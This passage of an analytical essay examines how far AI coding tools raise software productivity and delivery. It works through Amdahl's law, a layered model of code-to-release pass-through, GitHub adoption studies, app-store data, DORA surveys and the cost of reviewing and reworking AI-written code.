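Epoch AI, a research organisation, adapted the method to pull requests by 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex code. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which they contributed included work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. The three language models that made the estimates ranked the pull requests similarly, but the highest estimate of hours was typically 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI calls its result an upper bound too, since without AI the engineers would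 have built less or built it differently.

### From conversations to the whole economy

Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory used similar estimates to calculate a gain for the US economy in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). They had Claude read 100,000 conversations from its chat service and estimate how long each task took with AI and how long a professional would have needed without it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI saved about 80% of the time.

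They then matched the conversations to O*NET, a US database of the tasks in each occupation, and assumed that the whole economy would adopt the AI of 2025 within ten years. This gave labour productivity growth of 1.8% a year over the decade. METR simplifies the calculation to the product of two numbers. The tasks that people regularly bring to Claude make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and the natural logarithm of a fivefold speedup is about 1.6. METR puts the total gain at roughly 17%.

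The logarithm comes from Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up small improvements across an economy. Applying it to a speedup as large as fivefold assumes that people spend the same share of their time on a task however fast it gets. The engineer with the documents and pull requests kept the same split of time, so the rule gives the right answer in that example. Half the day times the logarithm of 2 is about 0.35, which corresponds to the 41% increase in value.

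METR thinks the estimate is probably too high, although O*NET's focus on old tasks might suggest the opposite. An O*NET task is a group of tasks, such as preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters", and people bring Claude the ones it does fastest. For example, an office worker might spend nine hours a week on memos that require phone calls and judgement, where AI doesn't help, and one hour on memos that summarise documents, where AI makes the work five times as fast. Claude's records contain only the summaries. Applying their speedup to all ten hours gives a saving of eight hours a week, when the true saving on the old tasks is 48 minutes. If AI then leads the worker to write many more summaries and fewer of the other memos, the total time on memos may not change, and the data won't show the shift.

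Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that people probably choose tasks where Claude is most useful. They also point out that a conversation doesn't show the time someone spends afterwards checking and correcting the result.

Anthropic has since revised the figure to allow for tasks at which Claude fails. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) lowered the estimated gain from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for the chat service and 1.0 for businesses that connect their own software to Claude. They also estimated the gain without assuming that each task takes a constant share of working time. Before any allowance for failures, that gain is 0.7 to 0.9 points if the tasks within a job are poor substitutes for one another and 2.2 to 2.6 points if they are good substitutes.

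The result also depends on how often a task must appear in the data to count. With a larger sample of a million conversations, Appel and colleagues set the threshold at 200 appearances because that reproduced the original 1.8 points. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given about 5 points a year. All these versions use a single speedup for each O*NET task, so METR's criticism applies to them as well.

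## Why faster coding need not shorten a project

The measures of speed and value so far describe what one person gets done. A customer waiting for a feature also depends on the people who decide, review, test and release. The case for thinking that AI coding tools won't bring the feature much sooner, often called the bottleneck argument, has four premises:

- Coding takes up only part of a project's lead time.
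- AI doesn't speed up the other parts.
- Extra code can't make up for a shortage of review, testing or decisions.
- The hours that programmers save on coding don't go into the slow stages.

If coding is only part of the lead time and nothing else speeds up, faster coding can save at most the time coding used to take. The premises about extra code and saved hours rule out ways to save more.

The essay published by O'Reilly goes further, concluding that the speed of writing code was never a bottleneck. It names product decisions, design reviews, testing, compliance, infrastructure and release processes as the bottlenecks. That conclusion is too strong, because coding can account for a good share of the lead time without being the slowest stage.

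### Amdahl's law and a 20-day feature

Suppose a feature takes 20 days, 6 of which are spent coding. Doubling the speed of coding saves 3 days, so the feature takes 17. Even if coding took no time, the feature would still take 14 days.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the general relation. If a stage takes a share p of the original time and becomes s times as fast, then:

total speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

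Here p is 0.3. With s = 2, the total speedup is 1/0.85, or about 1.18. The total can't exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, however large s becomes.

Amdahl (1967) argued against building computers from many processors working side by side. About 40% of the instructions computers ran were housekeeping, which had to run in sequence. Even if designers cut this housekeeping by half or slightly more, the remainder would limit a machine to five to seven times its original speed. Amdahl concluded that work on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much.

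The limit applies to a job of fixed size. In a note to a 2007 reprint, Justin Rattner of Intel points out that on larger problems the sequential part can become negligible. A software team could likewise use its doubled coding speed to put twice as much into each feature. Coding would still take 6 days and the whole feature 20. Without AI, the same feature would have taken 26 days. Customers would get more in each feature but wait as long as before. These figures assume that a bigger feature needs no more review or testing, which is doubtful.

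When a team releases on a schedule, the time saved varies by feature. If releases are 14 days apart, a feature finished three days earlier will usually go out in the same release. About 3 times in 14, it goes out in the previous release and reaches customers two weeks sooner, so the average saving is still three days.

### How much of a project is coding?

In *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues asked 484 Microsoft developers in India and the United States how they had spent their last five working days. Coding took about 11% of the time, slightly less than meetings and other communication at 12%. Debugging took 9%, designing systems 6% and code review 5%. The shares varied widely between people. Only 8% of the developers invited completed the survey, which ran in the summer of 2024, during a Microsoft security drive that may have taken time away from new features.

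Estimates of the share of developers' time spent coding depend on what counts as coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites two surveys, by the research firm IDC and the software company Atlassian, that put it at 16%. It also cites a study that put it at more than 60% by including related work such as debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). The narrow definition suits autocomplete, but the wider one is probably more relevant to agents, which also debug and refactor.

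None of these figures measures coding's share of lead time, which can be larger when programmers have fewer hours a week to code. At 11% of a 40-hour week, a programmer has 4.4 hours for new features, so twelve hours of coding take nearly three weeks. If AI halves the twelve hours, the feature is ready for review more than a week sooner. The bookshop's programmer, however, set aside two days for the receipts, so coding took up only a small part of the lead time.

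So coding is nearly always only part of the lead time. The clearest exception is when someone builds a small program for their own use. Coding may then be almost the whole project, because there is no reviewer, queue or release date. For other projects, we can't work out coding's share of the lead time from surveys of how developers spend their working weeks.

### When the other stages change speed

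Amdahl's law extends to any number of stages. In the version given by *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026), each stage has its own share of the original time, w, and its own speedup, s:

total speedup = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …)

A speedup below 1 means the stage has become slower. Suppose review took 4 of the 20 days. Coding now takes 3 days instead of 6, but the AI's output is longer and harder to check, so review takes 7 days instead of 4 and the feature still takes 20 days. The programmer may well not notice. In the survey behind *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), the question about hours saved covered the respondent's own AI tool but not time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material.

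AI can also speed up the other stages. In *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems*, Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft write that even a tenfold improvement in coding productivity brings only modest end-to-end gains. They call this an Amdahl's law effect but publish no measurements of it. (Tenfold faster coding would shorten the 20-day feature to 14.6 days.) Their remedy is to automate more of the process. One agent searches code and usage data for parts of a program worth improving and sets up a test of success. A group of coding agents then tests changes against it, and an AI reviewer criticises the results before a person sees them.

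A Microsoft team working this way produced 0.35 pull requests per engineer-hour. Pavlenko and colleagues estimate that this is 4.7 times the rate of manual work and 3 times that of the best agentic coding tools. But the rate excludes the 57% of the team's time spent building the system and connecting it to projects. When all hours are counted, the rate is about 2 times that of manual work and 1.3 times that of agentic coding, although the share of time spent on setup should fall. The figures also exclude the time pull requests then spend waiting for human review. Part of the reviewing is automated, but the evidence so far that this shortens review cycles is only anecdotal.

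The tasks were also unusually easy to automate, because a computer can measure whether a program runs faster or uses less memory, though it can't measure in the same way whether the bookshop should offer receipts. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) finds a similar pattern in earlier studies of coding assistants, with gains where work is easy to check and losses where it is hard to check.

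### Can more code replace review and decisions?

Faster coding can sometimes shorten a project. A team that can't agree on the layout of a receipt could build three versions in an afternoon and show them to customers, which may be quicker than another week of meetings. *When Code Gets Cheap* borrows a distinction between requirements that people can work out in advance and those they can discover only by experimenting with working software. Writing code quickly is a good substitute for discussion in the second case. But somebody still has to choose a version, and that version still has to be reviewed.

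The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well one input can replace another. When σ is zero, production needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is below 1, plenty of one input can't make up for a shortage of the other.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang use σ in a model of their six layers of software production, from lines of code up to releases. The output of a layer, y, combines what arrives from the layer below, x, with the effort that goes in at that layer, e:

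y = [αx^ρ + (1 − α)e^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight α measures how much the layer relies on what comes from below. Effort can be a person's own work, which AI may make more productive, or AI output that a person has reviewed. Unreviewed AI output does not count as effort unless the AI is reliable enough to need no review.

Now suppose AI multiplies the input from below by A, while effort stays the same. Dividing the new output by the old gives the pass-through, the factor by which this layer's output grows:

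[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ (theta) is the percentage by which the layer's output rises when the input from below rises by 1%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate σ at about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, a value they use as an illustration, and the input doubles, the bracket comes to 0.5625, because 2 to the power of −3 is 1/8. Raising 0.5625 to the power of −1/3 gives 1.21, so twice as much code yields 21% more output at the next layer. With unlimited code, the term with A disappears and the result is 1.26, a gain of 26%. Doubling the input therefore achieves about four-fifths of the largest possible gain.

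The θ that best fits their data is higher, about 0.75. Doubled input then yields 43% more output and unlimited input 59%.

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. With θ at 0.5, unlimited input raises output by 26% if σ is 0.25, by 100% if it is 0.5 and by 700% if it is 0.75. There is no ceiling if σ is 1 or above. When σ is 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with θ in place of p and A in place of s, so the σ estimate of 0.25 implies a tighter limit than Amdahl's law. However, Amdahl's law, as used above, gives the lead time of one feature, while the layered model gives throughput.

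### Why it matters where a tool enters

A gain loses something at every layer it passes through, so a tool that acts close to the release has an advantage. With the fitted values (θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25) at every layer, the formula gives these increases in releases:

| Layer where output grows | Releases if output there doubles | Releases if output there is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +8% | +9% |
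| Files | +11% | +14% |
| Commits | +17% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +25% | +32% |
| Projects | +43% | +59% |

Doubling the number of pull requests increases releases more than an unlimited increase in lines of code would. Autocomplete acts only on lines, so its gains must pass through five layers to reach releases, compared with two for an autonomous agent's gains in pull requests.

The data partly support this. Demirer, Musolff and Yang fitted θ and σ to autocomplete alone, then calculated the effects agents would have if they too acted directly only on lines of code. For interactive agents, the calculated effects on files, commits and pull requests were roughly two thirds smaller than the measured ones. For autonomous agents, the calculated effect was close to the measured one for commits but far too low for pull requests. Agents seem to act on the higher layers directly, as the model assumes.

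The estimate of σ is less secure. It comes from fitting two numbers to the effects at five layers, assuming both numbers are the same everywhere. Demirer, Musolff and Yang call their model highly stylised and the exercise suggestive. The low value also depends heavily on the steep drop between the effect on lines of code and the effect on files. If autocomplete led people to accept wordier code that did nothing extra, that drop would exaggerate the bottleneck. They reply that programmers accept or reject each autocomplete suggestion. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since people also accept wordy suggestions. An estimate from companies that build AI models implies weaker bottlenecks.

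### Where the freed time goes

The pass-through formula holds human effort at the later layers fixed. Demirer, Musolff and Yang acknowledge this as a significant simplification, because in practice developers will reallocate their time.

Whether people can move between coding and checking can make a large difference. For example, a team of ten has 50 working days a week between them. If a feature needs three days of coding and two of review and testing, six people can code while four check, and the team finishes ten features a week. If AI halves the coding time to a day and a half but everyone stays in the same role, the four checkers can still handle only ten features a week, and unchecked code piles up. If people can move freely, each feature needs three and a half days in total, and the team finishes about 14 a week, with nearly six people checking. That is 43% more, the gain Amdahl's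 law gives when a stage that takes 60% of the work doubles in speed.

Reassigning people is harder in practice than in this example. A reviewer has to know the code, and a programmer with spare time can't approve a contract or decide what the company should sell.

There is some evidence that engineers shift time to testing and reviewing. Vella and Blincoe asked engineers twice how AI had changed what they spent their time on. The second time, 42% shifted their answers towards more time on testing and 40% towards more time on reviewing. On average, however, the engineers still said they spent less time on testing than without AI. Only 8% shifted towards both less writing and more reviewing, though many had already reported much less writing the first time, which left little room for a further fall. Reviewing could also take more time because there was more code to read, so the figures don't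 show that the queues got shorter.

Other freed time goes into new work. Respondents in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* often used coding agents for exploration, for unfamiliar code and for tasks they would otherwise have put off. They gave 44 descriptions of work they had done in the past month only because the agent existed, and in just one did they say the work would have happened anyway, more slowly. The wording of the question invited that result, so it shows that saved hours can go to something other than review, but not what share of all agent use is new work. Some of the new work never produces a commit, and the rest may join the same review queue.

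The data behind the layered model come from developers who were free to rearrange their time, so the fitted σ reflects any rearranging they did in roughly the first 30 weeks after adopting a tool. It can't reflect slower changes, such as a company hiring testers instead of programmers.

### Weak links, O-rings and chains of AI steps

The layered model applies an older idea from economics to a single production process. In 1993 Michael Kremer published the O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It describes products that require many tasks, any one of which can ruin the whole if it fails. The chances of success multiply, so ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time will all succeed only about 60% of the time. If each succeeds 99% of the time, that rises to about 90%. Improving one step is therefore worth more when the others are already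 reliable.

Charles Jones used a related idea, weak links, in 2011 to explain differences between rich and poor countries. Plentiful machinery, for example, is of little use without steady electricity. In a 2026 paper on AI, Jones calculated that fully automating tasks that make up a share s of spending can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − s). If s is 30%, the limit is 1.43, the same as for instant coding in the 20-day feature. Demirer, Musolff and Yang show that Jones's formula is a special case of their own ceiling, with σ equal to 0.5.

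*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), a paper with the same first author, also multiplies chances of success but reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It treats work as a sequence of steps, each of which a person can do by hand or have AI do and then check. If AI does several adjacent steps as a chain, it passes its work from one step to the next, and a person checks only the final result. If the AI fails at any step, it has to try the whole chain again. The expected time for the chain is therefore the time for one round of instructing and checking, divided by the chance that every step succeeds.

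In one example, each step takes five hours by hand, or one hour to instruct and check the AI. The AI always succeeds at easy steps but succeeds only one time in ten at hard ones. A hard step would therefore take ten hours on average with AI, so people do those by hand. A job with five easy steps and five hard ones takes 50 hours without AI. If easy and hard steps alternate, AI cuts this to 30 hours, because someone has to instruct and check the AI separately for each easy step. If the easy steps come in a row, one hour of instructing and checking covers all five, and the job takes 26 hours.

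Another of their examples shows how gains can arrive suddenly. A job has a short step that requires an expensive specialist and is hard for AI, followed by a long, easy step. Cost is time multiplied by the wage. While the AI's chance of completing the easy step is below 25%, doing everything by hand is cheapest, at a cost of 18. Between 25% and 77%, using AI for only the easy step is cheapest, and the cost falls slowly to about 12.5. Above 77%, chaining the two steps under one cheaper worker is cheapest, and the cost drops to about 4 at 90% and to 2 at 100%. Raising the AI's chance of success from 25% to 77% therefore cuts the cost by less than a third, while raising it from 77% to 90% cuts the remaining cost by about two thirds.

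That example is about cost. A company could save money by chaining steps and still make its customers wait longer. When the AI's reliability is just above 77%, it needs so many attempts that the job takes nearly twice as long as it did when the specialist handled the hard step. Chaining saves time only once reliability reaches about 85%.

If chains like these become practical in software, the assumption that AI speeds up only coding will no longer hold, because some of the checks between stages will disappear. Writing code, testing it and preparing a pull request are good candidates because they are adjacent steps. The evidence so far is indirect. Demirer, Horton and colleagues found that, across many occupations, the tasks done by AI tend to be consecutive, and that AI does a smaller share of the work in jobs where the suitable tasks are scattered. Both findings fit the theory, but neither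 measures how long a project takes.

The theory also assumes that checking a whole chain takes no longer than checking its last step. That is plausible for a report whose conclusions a reader can judge without following every calculation. But a reviewer approving 2,000 lines of unreviewed code has far more to read than one approving 200, unless automated tests can do most of the checking.

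## Delivery: what release records show

Demirer and colleagues built their layered model to explain a pattern in GitHub's records. They followed more than 100,000 developers before and after they adopted an AI tool, and found that the tools' effect shrank at almost every step from code to release. About half a year after adopting interactive agents, developers were changing 741% more lines of code than expected from the comparison group and opening 65% more pull requests, but releases were up only 20%.

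The gap between 741% and 20% is too large for most objections to fully explain. The 20% figure is much less certain because it depends on how the researchers chose the comparison group and what they counted as a release.

### Finding the adopters

No public list shows who uses AI on GitHub. For autocomplete, the researchers used the dates on which people subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when autocomplete was the only AI tool in the subscription. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied those dates and the date each subscriber first used Copilot's interactive agent. For the other tools, the researchers looked for traces in public code. Claude Code automatically reads a file called CLAUDE.md, so they took a developer's first change to such a file as the date of adoption. Autonomous agents are easier to spot because GitHub's agent opens pull requests from its own account and Codex gives its branches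 names that begin with "codex/".

This method misses anyone who uses AI only on private code. When the researchers checked it against GitHub's internal data for November 2025, it had found 24% of the people using autonomous agents. Those people did 73% of their agent work in public, so the study covers most of their agent work but leaves out the other 76% of users.

### The comparison group

The researchers compared each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier and never adopted any of the tools in the study. Among the developers who qualified, they picked the one whose number of commits over the preceding eleven weeks was closest to the adopter's. Where they knew the adoption date only from Microsoft's data, they matched by week instead and required both developers to have made a commit and opened a pull request that week.

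Because both people had to be active at that point, the tool doesn't get the credit for a busy spell that had already begun.

Using the previous year for comparison guards against hidden AI use in the comparison group. It also avoids relying on active developers who still weren't using AI in 2025, who may have been an unusual group, perhaps losing interest in programming. However, the estimate can also include the effects of anything else that changed for developers between the two years.

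The researchers divided each developer's weekly output by that developer's average before adoption, then subtracted the same figure for the matched developer. Their preferred estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting should be over.

### The effects, stage by stage

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
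| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | +30% |

"Projects" means the number of different projects a developer contributes to in a week, whether or not anyone finishes them. The column for autonomous agents shows only what the agents wrote, as a percentage of what the developer previously produced. Some sums look slightly off because of rounding.

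The best-known figures, 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases, come from the last column. Nobody in the study went from no AI to all three tools, although MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) presents the figures as a comparison with developers who didn't use AI. The 36% gain in commits comes from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the 109% gain comes from people who adopted agents in 2025, many of whom probably had autocomplete already. If the gains multiply instead of adding up, the total for commits rises from 180% to about 230%, while the total for releases rises only from 30% to about 33%.

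Pairing figures from different columns is a more serious mistake. The 741% for lines belongs with the 20% for releases because both describe interactive agents, and the 1,628% belongs with the 30%.

The 30% also includes no separate figure for autonomous agents, because an agent can't publish a release by itself. Autonomous agents may still affect releases, but the interactive-agent figures include people who had also adopted an autonomous agent, and nobody can split a release into the parts due to each kind of agent.

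Releases rose 38% for people who adopted GitHub's autonomous agent and 29% for people who adopted Claude Code, but only 1% for Copilot's interactive agent and 0.2% for Codex. The 1% figure comes from fewer than 1,000 people and is consistent with anything from a 15% fall to a 17% rise. The differences may come from the tools or from the people who chose them, and the data can't separate the two.

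### Whose output rose

Every developer counts equally in these averages, however much they produce. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, although together they make only 11% more commits.

The least active developers gained most. With interactive agents, commits rose 217% in the least active quarter of developers and 62% in the most active quarter. In a second calculation, which measured the change in absolute numbers within each tenth of developers, the most active tenth made only 12% more commits. The tenth with the most releases had 0.7% fewer releases than expected, which is not a detectable change. Very active developers produce a large share of all software on GitHub, so total output probably grew by less than the headline percentages suggest.

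The release figures also leave out most of the sample. A percentage change can't be calculated from a starting value of zero, so the researchers dropped everyone without a release in the eleven weeks before adoption. That left 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code adopters. The estimate could be too low because it excludes people who shipped their first product with AI.

### What counts as a release

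To count a developer's releases in a given week, the researchers listed every project the developer had made a commit to in the past twelve weeks. They then counted how many of those projects put out at least one release that week. A release counts no matter who made it, and several releases of the same project in one week count as one.

A developer's release count can go up by this measure without any project releasing more often. Someone who contributes to two projects that each release weekly has a count of two. If AI makes it easier to help with a third, the count goes up to three, although all three projects release as often as before. Interactive agents raised the number of projects by 26% and the number of releases by 20%, so much of the increase in releases may come from developers contributing to more projects. However, the two figures cover different sets of developers, and the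 paper doesn't test this explanation. The measure can also understate an increase in releases, because it doesn't count the additional releases when a project goes from one a week to several.

Release records also don't show the size of a release, so a corrected typo counts as much as a year's work. If AI led people to split their work into smaller commits, that would inflate the counts at the later stages and hide some of the shrinkage. The researchers checked for this and found that the average number of lines per commit did not fall.

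### Were they about to be busy anyway?

The matching accounts for people who are already busy when they adopt a tool, but not for those who may adopt one because a busy period is about to start. The researchers tested for this by running the same analysis on two products without AI, GitHub Pro and Docker. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra collaboration features. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run, so it behaves the same on any computer, and it leaves a file in the project much as Claude Code does.

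Adopters of both products had a burst of activity that mostly faded within about five weeks. In weeks 21 to 30, the effect on commits was 14% for GitHub Pro, which is within the margin of error, and 23% for Docker. Docker may itself make people more productive, so the researchers treat its figures as an upper limit on the bias. If all 23 points were bias, interactive agents would still have raised commits by 86%.

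The same test is much less reassuring for autocomplete and for releases:

| | Docker | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +183% | +228% | +741% |
| Files | +68% | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +23% | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +22% | +11% | +65% |
| Releases | +12% | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues write that the effects of the non-AI products are much smaller at every stage. They are smaller than the effects of interactive agents, but Docker's effect on files, pull requests and releases is larger than autocomplete's. Docker's effect also drops steeply from lines to files. A similar pattern can evidently appear without AI, which weakens the researchers' estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity of substitution. They fitted that estimate to the autocomplete column alone.

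Other studies offer some support for the autocomplete results. The 36% increase in commits is not far from the 26% increase in completed tasks that Cui and colleagues found in field experiments with random assignment. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes another study, which compared software packages written in the programming languages Python and R and estimated that Copilot led to 17.8% more releases of the Python packages. That study had no data on which packages' developers used Copilot.

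Subtracting Docker's 12% from the 20% for interactive agents leaves a gain in releases of about 8 percentage points, with an interval from roughly −3 to 18. This may subtract too much, since packaging a program properly could well help people release it. Still, the evidence that agents increase the amount of code is far stronger than the evidence that they increase releases.

The timing is evidence that the tools increased commits. The effect of interactive agents on commits was still 109% after six months, by which time an ordinary busy spell should have ended. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the effect also rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025, and a busy spell would not easily explain that rise.

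A long busy spell could still explain the apparent effect. Someone who begins an eight-month project might set up Claude Code on the first day, and the project's output would then look like an effect of the tool. The researchers also leave out the weeks after each developer's last recorded commit, for both adopters and comparison developers. If adopters are more likely than comparison developers to work hard for a while and then stop altogether, those still in the data will look too productive.

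### More apps, but no more use

GitHub's overall totals fit the individual results. From early 2025, monthly merged pull requests and new public projects both rose above the trend of the previous six years, and pull requests rose more. Demirer and colleagues then looked at four marketplaces to see whether software was reaching customers.

Developers added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New apps on the Google Play Store fell from more than 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to about 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026, although that growth began in 2024, before agents were common. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

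The researchers then totalled the use of each month's new apps over their first three months. They measured use by installations for Google and Chrome, and by the number of ratings for Apple, which doesn't publish downloads. Total use stayed roughly flat for Apple and Google apps and kept falling for Chrome extensions. Because there were more new apps, average use per app fell.

A growing share of the new apps had almost no users. The share of Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. The increase on Google Play was smaller.

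Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations, and the data fit both. The first is that the extra apps are not very good, because AI has made it quick to write and publish an app, but testing it, polishing it and working out what people want are still slow. The second is that the apps may be as good as before, but people have limited attention, and search rankings and recommendations can promote only so many.

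They go further and conclude that the new apps have not improved the match between people and software either. They argue that better-matched apps would at least reach a small audience, and the share of apps that do so is falling. But the number of such apps can rise even as their share falls. If Apple's store gets twice as many new apps and the share with at least ten ratings drops from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings still rises by a third. Some people may well have found a niche app that suits them better than what they had.

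The marketplace figures also cover only new apps, so they would not show improvements a company made with AI to an app it launched in 2019. They exclude software that companies write for their own staff or sell directly to other businesses, which accounts for much professional programming.

### Cursor and the two-month burst

He and colleagues followed 806 open-source projects that had added a settings file for Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had not. The matching took into account six months of each project's history, so that growing projects were compared with other growing projects.

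In the first month after adoption, commits rose 55% and the number of lines added was three to five times as high as expected. In the second month commits were up only 14.5%, and after that neither measure showed a significant gain. He and colleagues also scanned the code with SonarQube, which looks for likely bugs, security holes and badly organised code. Warnings rose 30% and complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, rose 42%. These increases lasted longer than the gains in output. The share of duplicated code did not change significantly.

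Much of this increase comes from having more code, since both measures are totals for the whole project. After allowing for size and other differences, He and colleagues found no effect of Cursor on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. The problem with AI-written code therefore looks smaller than the 42% figure suggests.

The researchers also estimated that doubling a project's code complexity cut the number of lines added in the following month by about 65%. But complexity would have to triple to cancel the benefit of Cursor, and it rose by less than half, so it can't be the main reason the burst ended. The researchers suspect that many people got frustrated and stopped using the tool. In line with this, they still found a gain in months when people were actively updating their Cursor settings, although people may also update the settings because they are busy.

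These results seem hard to reconcile with a gain in commits that lasts half a year. Part of the difference is that a settings file shows only that one person tried Cursor, and the project's other contributors may have worked as before. The tools also differed. Cursor made its agent the default only in February 2025, near the end of the adoption period, while the other study's adopters used agents throughout and had better models by the end of the year. The gain also shrank with Copilot's interactive agent, though less sharply, from 107% more commits in the first ten weeks to 43% in weeks 21 to 30.

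He and his colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to companies, which can require people to review code and to keep using a tool. Their study found a short-lived increase in coding, but it did not measure releases, so it does not show what happened to delivery.

### The DORA surveys

In its latest annual survey, DORA asked technology workers about delivery directly and received nearly 5,000 responses (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025, *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*). People who used AI more reported higher delivery throughput, which DORA defines broadly to include the time from commit to production. They also reported more instability, meaning more failed changes and unplanned repairs.

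The throughput result reversed the 2024 finding, when a survey of about 3,000 people linked AI to slower delivery, according to TechTarget's *Google DORA*. DORA interprets the change as a sign that teams have adapted to working faster, but that the systems around them can't yet handle the extra speed safely.

According to DORA's summary, AI adoption "improves" throughput and "increases" instability, but the survey can't establish that AI caused either change. RedMonk (2025) quotes more careful wording, which compares two people with the same traits, environment and processes and predicts what the one with higher AI adoption "will report". But a survey can only account for the traits it measures. A well-run company may both adopt AI early and release often, and a person who likes AI may give more favorable answers about everything. The same heavy users also reported better code quality, team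 performance and product performance. This makes the instability finding more interesting than the rest, because enthusiasm alone would lead people to report less instability.

The change between the two years is also weak evidence of improvement over time, because the tools changed and the surveys had different numbers of respondents, who may not have come from similar companies. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared. Nathen Harvey of DORA was still presenting the 2025 results at a London conference in 2026, in a talk titled *AI is an Amplifier*.

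### Has lead time fallen?

More releases don't necessarily mean a shorter wait for each feature. If the bookshop's programmers start a second product with its own fortnightly release, the number of releases doubles, but customers wait just as long for each feature. Lead time can also fall without extra releases, if a feature is ready in time for an earlier scheduled release. GitHub's release records don't show lead time because they don't include the date when work on a feature started.

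There is very little direct evidence of how AI tools affect delivery time. None of the studies above compared how long teams with and without AI took to get features from the start of work to users. DORA comes closest, but it measures time only from the commit and relies on what people remember and choose to report.

Companies that sell development tools have better records, but they also have an interest in the results. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* describes data from the company's own customers, in which developers with AI completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests while their organisations' delivery measures stayed flat. A reader could easily mistake these numbers for results from DORA's survey.

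More recent figures come from CircleCI, which runs automated checks on its customers' code. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, from its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), drew on more than 22 million runs of these checks in August 2026. Activity on feature branches, which hold unfinished work, had risen 40% since the first quarter. The checks were finishing faster and succeeding more often than at the start of the year, but most teams weren't shipping faster.

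The data suggest that the extra code is piling up somewhere before release, but they don't justify calculating the effect on lead time. Little's law would make the average lead time 40% longer if unfinished work had risen 40% and the rate of finishing had stayed the same. But one branch can trigger many checks, and agents may run them more often, so unfinished work may not have risen that much.

Individual companies' announcements are even harder to interpret. At Spotify, the number of changes merged each month more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). This figure has no comparison group and doesn't measure how long listeners waited for a new feature. Spotify responded to the increase by reviewing its testing, its monitoring and its ability to undo faulty changes.

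## Checking, rework and waiting for review

Finished code can sit for days because nobody has verified it yet. Verification means reading, testing and reviewing code to establish that it does what it should. Programmers have always had to do this, but those who write code by hand know why each part is there by the time they finish. A programmer who gets 300 lines from an agent has to work that out afterwards, and so does the colleague who reviews the code.

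### Who pays for the checking

The work of checking and correcting code falls on different people. The programmer using the agent reads and tests its output before submitting it. A reviewer then reads it, often without having seen the instructions given to the agent. If the reviewer finds a mistake, or if both of them miss one, somebody has to do rework, which means correcting or rewriting code that had seemed finished. That may be a third programmer, months later.

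AI saves the team time only if the total is lower than it would have been by hand. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, put this as a condition on human time: reviewing plus expected rework must take less time than doing the task manually. They treat the AI's draft as free. With the time for prompting added, the condition is:

G + V + pR < H

G is the time spent prompting the AI, V is the time the author and the reviewer spend checking, p is the probability that the change needs rework, and R is how long that rework takes. H is the time the team would need to make the change by hand, including review and repair.

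Suppose a change takes four hours without AI. With AI, prompting takes half an hour, checking takes an hour and a half, and three changes in ten need three hours of rework each. Expected rework is then 0.9 hours per change, which brings the total to 2.9 hours and saves the team an average of 1.1 hours. A developer who counts only the prompting time will think AI saved 3.5 hours.

The team saves an average of 1.1 hours per change. On seven changes out of ten, it spends two hours and saves two. On the other three, which need rework, it spends five hours and loses one. The average saving would fall to zero if checking took 2.6 hours, or if two thirds of the changes needed rework.

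Checking less is not a free way to save time, because more mistakes then get through. Bartolucci and Vivo write the probability that an error survives r hours of review as:

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

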